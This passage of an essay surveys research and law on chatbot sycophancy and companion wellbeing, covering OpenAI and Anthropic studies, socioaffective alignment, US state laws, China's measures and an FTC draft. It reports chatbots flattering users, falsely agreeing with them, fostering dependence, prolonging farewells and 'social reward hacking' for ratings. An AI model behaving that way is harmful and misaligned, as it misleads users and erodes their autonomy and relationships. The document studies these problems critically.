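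OpenAI went further than measurement. It wrote guidelines for good and bad replies, had mental health experts review them, and trained GPT-5 to follow them. This is one of the clearest cases of a company training a chatbot towards something like wellbeing. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated test scored the new model at 97% and the previous GPT-5 at 50%. (The two results come from different comparisons, but the automated one looks more flattering.)

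Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether a reply was desirable, which limits how precise any target based on their judgment can be. OpenAI does not separately report how often its classifier agreed with the clinicians, and it reports how the replies changed but not what happened to the users.

In OpenAI's earlier work with MIT, researchers compared a classifier's labels with users' survey answers, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* puts the number surveyed at more than 4,000. But this comparison doesn't show whether the labels predict how someone will be doing next year.

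Anthropic's study covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's risk of causing this, from none to severe. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, at about one conversation in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

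The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard because there are only four levels. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Anthropic could see whether a risk had led to harm only when users said so in the same conversation. Some did, writing things like "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out people who regretted the message and never came back. The researchers did not follow users across conversations, and protecting their privacy was probably worth losing that information.

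The researchers also tested whether ordinary training would reduce the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. The researchers then used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and selected those it scored highest, much as Chai had picked engaging replies. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A company that wants to preserve users' independence probably has to reward it explicitly.

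In a much smaller study, but one of real companion chatbots, Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people read each conversation and checked it for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. Their agreement was generally good, with a median score of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of conversations, but only 10.5% contained a visible harm, so most of what the list picks up is not obviously harmful. For example, the list includes sharing one's private life, which many people want a companion for.

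The researchers then tried to automate the labelling and got satisfactory results for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The detectors missed every case of the other two, in which users compulsively returned to the chatbot or said they no longer needed to talk to anyone else. These two behaviours came up only six times combined, but they are among the clearest signs that a chatbot is crowding out other support.

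A detector that does well in tests may be unreliable in an app, where the behavior it looks for is rarer. The test samples contained one message showing the behavior for every four that didn't. In such a sample, if a detector caught 90% of the messages showing the behavior and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, 92% of its flags would be correct. But users deferred to the chatbot about their own emotions in only about 0.7% of their messages, and at that rate about 24% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty with its own classifiers and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

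The researchers in these projects never followed users long enough to learn whether a better score meant that users were better off. The British trial of relationship-seeking models suggests a way to find out. A company could randomly assign consenting adults to an ordinary companion or to one trained for a better benchmark score, then measure their wellbeing and friendships months later. If users of the higher-scoring companion were no better off, the company would know to stop training on that benchmark.

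### Measures that disagree

No model could score perfectly on all these measures, because they reward different behavior. ELEPHANT treats hedging as a sign of sycophancy. Anthropic's scale rates a chatbot safest when it offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment, and it counts telling users whether they are good people as taking over their moral decisions. With the man who asks whether he was wrong to deceive his partner, a chatbot would score better on ELEPHANT by answering clearly and better on Anthropic's scale by asking about his own values. I would give him the clear answer, since people in the experiments on quarrels often took a neutral reply as approval.

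Measures of harm can also penalize honesty. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' cases, a woman felt bad after a conversation with her companion made her realize she shouldn't have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. In another, a woman who had cheated on her partner cried when a dating coach character encouraged her to think about how she had changed. The researchers list both reactions among the negative emotions that accompanied overreliance, but they may have been the start of treating someone better. A companion trained to prevent such feelings would learn to tell users they had done nothing wrong.

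### Socioaffective alignment

All the targets so far assume that a user's goals don't change while the chatbot tries to serve them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails in a long relationship, because the chatbot can change both what a person wants and how they judge what they are getting. Socioaffective alignment means making an AI system serve people's goals while taking into account how the system and its users influence each other.

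They call the main danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A companion could do this with social cues, flattering users to get good ratings or making them feel guilty about leaving, at the expense of their long-term wellbeing.

Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a single person, each linked to a basic psychological need:

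- **Now or later.** A companion can give people what they want today or challenge them in ways that help them grow. This bears on competence, the sense of being able to do things for oneself.
- **One's own choices or the chatbot's.** People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a companion's influence can threaten their autonomy.
- **The companion or other people.** A chatbot can ease loneliness and still make human relationships, with their compromises and arguments, seem harder. This bears on relatedness, the need to belong.

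Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot in January that she wants to see her friends every week. By June she sees them once a month and reports that she is perfectly content. Whether the chatbot has succeeded depends on whether it is judged by her goal in January or her feelings in June. Even asking her to reflect on whether she approves of the change doesn't resolve this, because six months with the chatbot may have influenced her judgment.

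Kirk and colleagues want research on real relationships over time, better theory about when an AI system has caused a change in someone, and tools that help users notice patterns they "would not reflectively endorse". They don't offer a score that would resolve the question. A simple tool could show the woman what she wrote in January and ask whether she still wants it. If she says that two of the friends were exhausting and she is happier without them, the companion should believe her. But she may be surprised by what she wrote, and would then have learned something that a satisfaction survey would have missed.

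### Who decides what is good for an adult?

Many people will object that a company shouldn't decide how adults live. Nguyen and colleagues take this objection seriously in their own work, acknowledging that calling a pattern "overreliance" makes assumptions about how people ought to find support and intimacy, and that this matters most for people with few alternatives. Someone who is housebound and has outlived their friends may reasonably prefer an evening with a chatbot to an evening alone. It is cruel to keep telling that person to call a friend, even if doing so earns the chatbot a high score on boundaries.

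The company's financial interests make the objection stronger. A business that charges for romance is badly placed to define a healthy relationship, and could easily settle on a definition of wellbeing that keeps users paying.

But a company can't avoid the decision by training on ratings, because that also shapes what users believe and want, and few users know this. There are at least three ways to limit the company's power over the training target.

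The company could let users set their own goals. One person might want comfort after work, another blunt comments on a novel and another help with making friends. The companion would be judged by the user's standard rather than the company's. This fits the view of Sharma and colleagues, who cite Carl Rogers, that people have to discover their values for themselves. It becomes a problem when a user chooses constant agreement. A company can reasonably allow that in a story or a pep talk, but the companion shouldn't agree with false claims about medication. It also shouldn't approve of a user lying to his partner, because he can't consent on the partner's behalf.

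A company could also ask for reflective consent, meaning agreement that people give when they understand the likely effects and would still give later. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships where another person has authority over them. A company could tell users that an agreeable companion tends to make people more certain they are right, let them choose it anyway, and ask again after a month. It should ask on a plain settings page, because users can hardly choose freely when a character they love is asking.

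Finally, the company could leave most decisions to the user and intervene only to prevent serious harm, such as suicide, violence or the reinforcement of a psychotic delusion. Few people would call that paternalism. Sharma and colleagues, who otherwise put users' own values first, accept that immediate safety should take priority in a crisis. These limits also protect other people who never agreed to the risk, such as those whom Jaswant Singh Chail and the man who blamed an AI company wanted to kill.

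I think a company should combine all three, with firm limits on serious harm and user-set goals for nearly everything else. It would still have to decide how sure to be before stepping in. Nguyen and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive measures, and they don't think automated detection alone can justify drastic ones. Even if three in four flags are wrong, a companion can ask people what they think before giving advice, since the question is only a small burden. But the company shouldn't use the same evidence to lock them out of a relationship they depend on or to call their family.

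## Laws on companion chatbots and what they leave out

Companies used to decide how candid a companion chatbot should be and when it should intervene. Since late 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and China have taken over some of those decisions. Their rules require companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, protect minors, respond to users in crisis, or change how the chatbot treats people. Only rules of the last kind can address false agreement, and in the United States those rules protect only minors.

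### The first laws in New York and California

New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026, and both are still in force.

California's definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, though it exempts some game characters and smart speakers. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines AI companions more narrowly, as systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, although many people confide in it.

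New York requires a notice telling every user that they are not talking to a human. It must appear at the start of a conversation, but not more than once a day, and at least every three hours during longer conversations, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It requires reminders every three hours, which must also suggest a break, only for users the company knows are minors. These notices may stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but in the experiments on quarrels, labelling advice as AI did not weaken the effect of flattery.

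Both states require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. California also requires companies to publish the details. Neither protocol has to cover threats to other people. Under either law, the chatbot should have referred Jaswant Singh Chail to a crisis service when he talked of dying, but his plan to kill the Queen would not have required any response.

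From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what their protocols are. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, as the dispute over Adam Raine's chats with ChatGPT suggests.

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Under California's SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. An adult whom a chatbot flattered into a bad decision can't sue under SB 243 for the flattery, because the law doesn't prohibit it.

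### Stricter rules for children in 2027

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York and California have since gone further than the rest by regulating what a chatbot may write to a child.

New York's governor signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, and lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. One is output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". Others include:

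- suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions
- claiming a personal relationship with the user
- presenting output as the chatbot's own opinions
- encouraging secrecy or isolation
- putting engagement ahead of safety

A company must check that a user is an adult before offering any of these features, and it can't rely on the user's word. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

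California's new law, SB 1119, is called "Adam's Law", presumably after Adam Raine. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from using excessive praise or flattery with a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or expressing romantic interest. The companion also must not discourage breaks, claim a special understanding of the child, or ask for purchases as a way of keeping the relationship going.

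By default, companions will limit children to one-hour sessions and two hours a day in total, send them no push notifications and keep no lasting memory of their conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue over breaches of many of the duties.

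The law also deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors without giving a date for the change. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the three-hourly reminders would lapse six months before their replacements begin. Independent audits don't start until 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Chai, which says it earns over $100 million a year, would currently be exempt.

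Companies can avoid most of these duties by excluding children, as Character.AI did in 2025. They can also skip age checks if they give every user the children's protections. This could protect adults from flattery too, but few companion companies are likely to do it, because adults would then face the one-hour limit.

### China's rule against pleasing users too much

China regulates how companion chatbots treat adults. Five government agencies published the final *Interim Measures* on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures came into force on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The law firm analysis *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first Chinese rules to treat "anthropomorphic inducement" as the core risk.

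China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering tools, and probably don't apply to companies outside China.

Article 8 of China's rules forbids "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harming their relationships with other people, according to the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 8 is the only rule among these laws that plainly restricts excessive agreement with adults, but it does not define "excessively". Because it lists catering, dependence and damaged relationships together, a company might also argue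 that catering alone does not violate the article.

Other provisions address problems that researchers have found in companion apps. When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. This would rule out many of the farewells De Freitas and colleagues recorded. A company must also show reminders after every two hours of continuous use and give further warnings to users who seem dependent. If someone's life is in danger, it must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

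The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. But the authorities can also suspend new registrations or, in serious cases, order a company to stop providing the service. App stores have to check that a companion has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

A rule against pleasing users does not guarantee truthful answers. Article 8 also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term Chinese authorities use for unwelcome accounts of the past. A companion chatbot in China may therefore be barred from giving a man an accurate answer about his country's history, even if it is free to tell him that he wronged his wife.

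### The four kinds of duty compared

| Law | Disclose | Protect minors | Respond to crisis | Change how the chatbot treats the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47, in force | Notice at the start and every three hours | No special duties | Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | None |
| California SB 243, in force | Notice if someone would be misled; warning that companions may not suit some minors | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | Published protocol with referrals; annual reports from July 2027 | None |
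| China's measures, in force | Notice that the user is talking to AI; content labels | No virtual partners or relatives; separate mode; parental controls | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | No excessive catering, induced dependence, manipulation or obstructed exits |
| New York Article 48, from January 2027 | No deceiving minors about being a machine | Age checks; no sexual content | No new protocol, but no promoting self-harm | For minors, no flattery, sycophancy, personal opinions or claimed relationship |
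| California SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | Repeated notices that children can understand | Age checks, time limits, parental controls and audits | Referrals; notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline | For minors, measures against excessive praise, emotional reliance and romance |

Italy acted against Replika under privacy law, which let the regulator order the company to stop processing users' data but did not set a standard for the chatbot's honesty.

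### Which laws reach false agreement

If the man who hid his job loss from his partner lived in California or New York, his companion chatbot could tell him that he had nothing to apologize for, and neither state's companion law would give him or his partner any remedy. In China, a regulator could argue that the reply catered to him excessively and damaged a real relationship, though one bad reply might not be enough.

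Of the laws that protect a 16-year-old, New York's new one comes closest to banning false agreement. Researchers use "sycophancy" for agreeing with a wrong answer as well as for empty praise, and a court might adopt that meaning. California's rule in SB 1119 is narrower because it covers "praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context. Without praising the user, a chatbot could still agree that it is fine to stop taking antidepressants. Other parts of the bill might apply, since they forbid treating a child's illness or discouraging the child from consulting a professional. They don't require the chatbot's answers to be correct.

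New York's wording may be too strict. Read literally, it could make a single flattering reply to a child a violation, and no company has shown that it can eliminate sycophancy from its chatbot. California's law requires reasonable measures, which allows for occasional failures but leaves prosecutors to argue about how much testing was reasonable.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot should be allowed to tell a girl that her poem is good when it is. But a cautious company might train its chatbot never to praise a child's work, which would be discouraging and no more honest.

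Some of New York's other bans could discourage candour. "I think you owe her an apology" might count as a banned personal opinion. "She has good reason to be upset" would probably be safer and makes much the same point. The attorney general can issue rules under the law and could use them to clarify this.

The restriction on memory is harder to get around. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. This could reduce sycophancy, since several models were more likely to take a user's side when they had a profile of that user. But it would also prevent a chatbot from noticing that a teenager has had the same fight with a friend three times this month. Article 48 contains no exception for safety, so it might even bar a chatbot from using a suicidal remark made the previous week. California's limit on memory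 does allow a chatbot to use information needed to keep a child safe.

All these rules are hard to check without an agreed test for sycophancy. SB 1119 requires companies to describe how they evaluated the risks to children and cite the public benchmarks they consulted, but it doesn't specify which ones to use. Existing benchmarks differ on whether a chatbot should judge a user's conduct at all, so a company could pick the one that makes its companion look best.

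### The FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy

A draft policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could apply to chatbots that falsely agree with adults, although the agency wrote it for a different purpose. The statement, published on 1 July 2026 under docket FTC-2026-0859, concerns "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC can already act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In the draft, it argues that an AI company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers its model away from accurate answers.

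Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies have spent years marketing their products, openly or by implication, as giving the best and most reliable answers the technology allows, so customers reasonably expect such answers. A company that steers its model towards some other goal without telling customers misleads them.

The FTC's draft is aimed at politics. President Trump had directed the agency by executive order to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's announcement (2026) gives Colorado's AI law as an example and suggests that federal law may override it. The draft would hold companies responsible even if they steered a model to obey a state law.

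Apart from its politics, the theory fits sycophancy fairly well. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a business plan is sound expects an honest assessment. If the company has trained the model partly to get thumbs-up ratings, the user may get approval instead and won't know why. OpenAI did not intend its April 2025 update to flatter users, but a claim can be deceptive under Section 5 without intent to deceive. The FTC might still decline to bring such a case, because its announcement is about "undisclosed ideological objectives" and wanting users' approval isn't an ideology.

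ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the draft misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Research on sycophancy supports part of this objection. Perez and colleagues found that models tended to agree with users even without RLHF, so models don't start out accurate and only get worse with later training. Companies also have to adjust a model to make it more candid, so regulators can't treat every adjustment as a departure from the truth.

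### The free-speech objection

The constitutional objection is that steering a model is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) relies on two US Supreme Court decisions, one that gave video games full protection as speech and another that treated a platform's choices about which content to present as editorial judgement. Fentonmiller points out that newspapers and news channels also promise accuracy while choosing what to print or broadcast. In 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced", because doing so would have required judging the news.

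This is a strong argument against letting a federal agency decide which political answers are accurate, but a weaker one against a case over a company's specific promise. If a company advertises that clinicians have tested its companion when they haven't, the FTC can punish the false advertisement without deciding what the chatbot may write. Fentonmiller accepts this kind of enforcement and approves of the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which had compared its "robot lawyer" to a human professional.

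Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway was not ready to hold in 2025 that it was. If other courts decide that it is, companies could also challenge New York's ban on sycophancy on free-speech grounds, because it restricts what a chatbot may write. The state would probably answer that it is protecting children and regulating a product's design.

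Comments on the FTC's draft policy statement closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing them, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads existing law, and courts could disagree.

### A companion openly sold as supportive

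Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avert deception through "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". Luka might therefore argue that it already tells customers what Replika is for by advertising a companion that is "always on your side".

But the slogan is ambiguous. A customer who expects an adviser and gets uncritical agreement has reason to feel misled. Customers who rely on Kuyda's talk of helping people make the right decisions would also expect the companion to tell them when they are wrong. The slogan is an even weaker defence when someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, because few people would take "on your side" to mean that the answer might be false.

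A disclosure that covered false agreement would have to be something like "This companion may agree with you when you are wrong, because we train it to keep you talking." Few companies would want to publish such a statement. Chai has come closest by openly promoting its app as engaging, so the theory might give it a better defence than it would give a rival that promises wellbeing while training for engagement.

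Even a clear disclosure may not work if it conflicts with the rest of the marketing. Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but is also marketed as telling the truth, unlike other AI, which "is built to agree with you". He thinks customers might struggle to reconcile the two messages. The same problem arises if a companion's settings disclose that it flatters users, but it repeatedly tells them it would never lie to them.

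A company could satisfy the FTC by disclosing that its companion flatters people, and still keep training it to do so. Such disclosure protects the company more reliably than the user, since warnings only partly helped in simulations by Chandra and colleagues.
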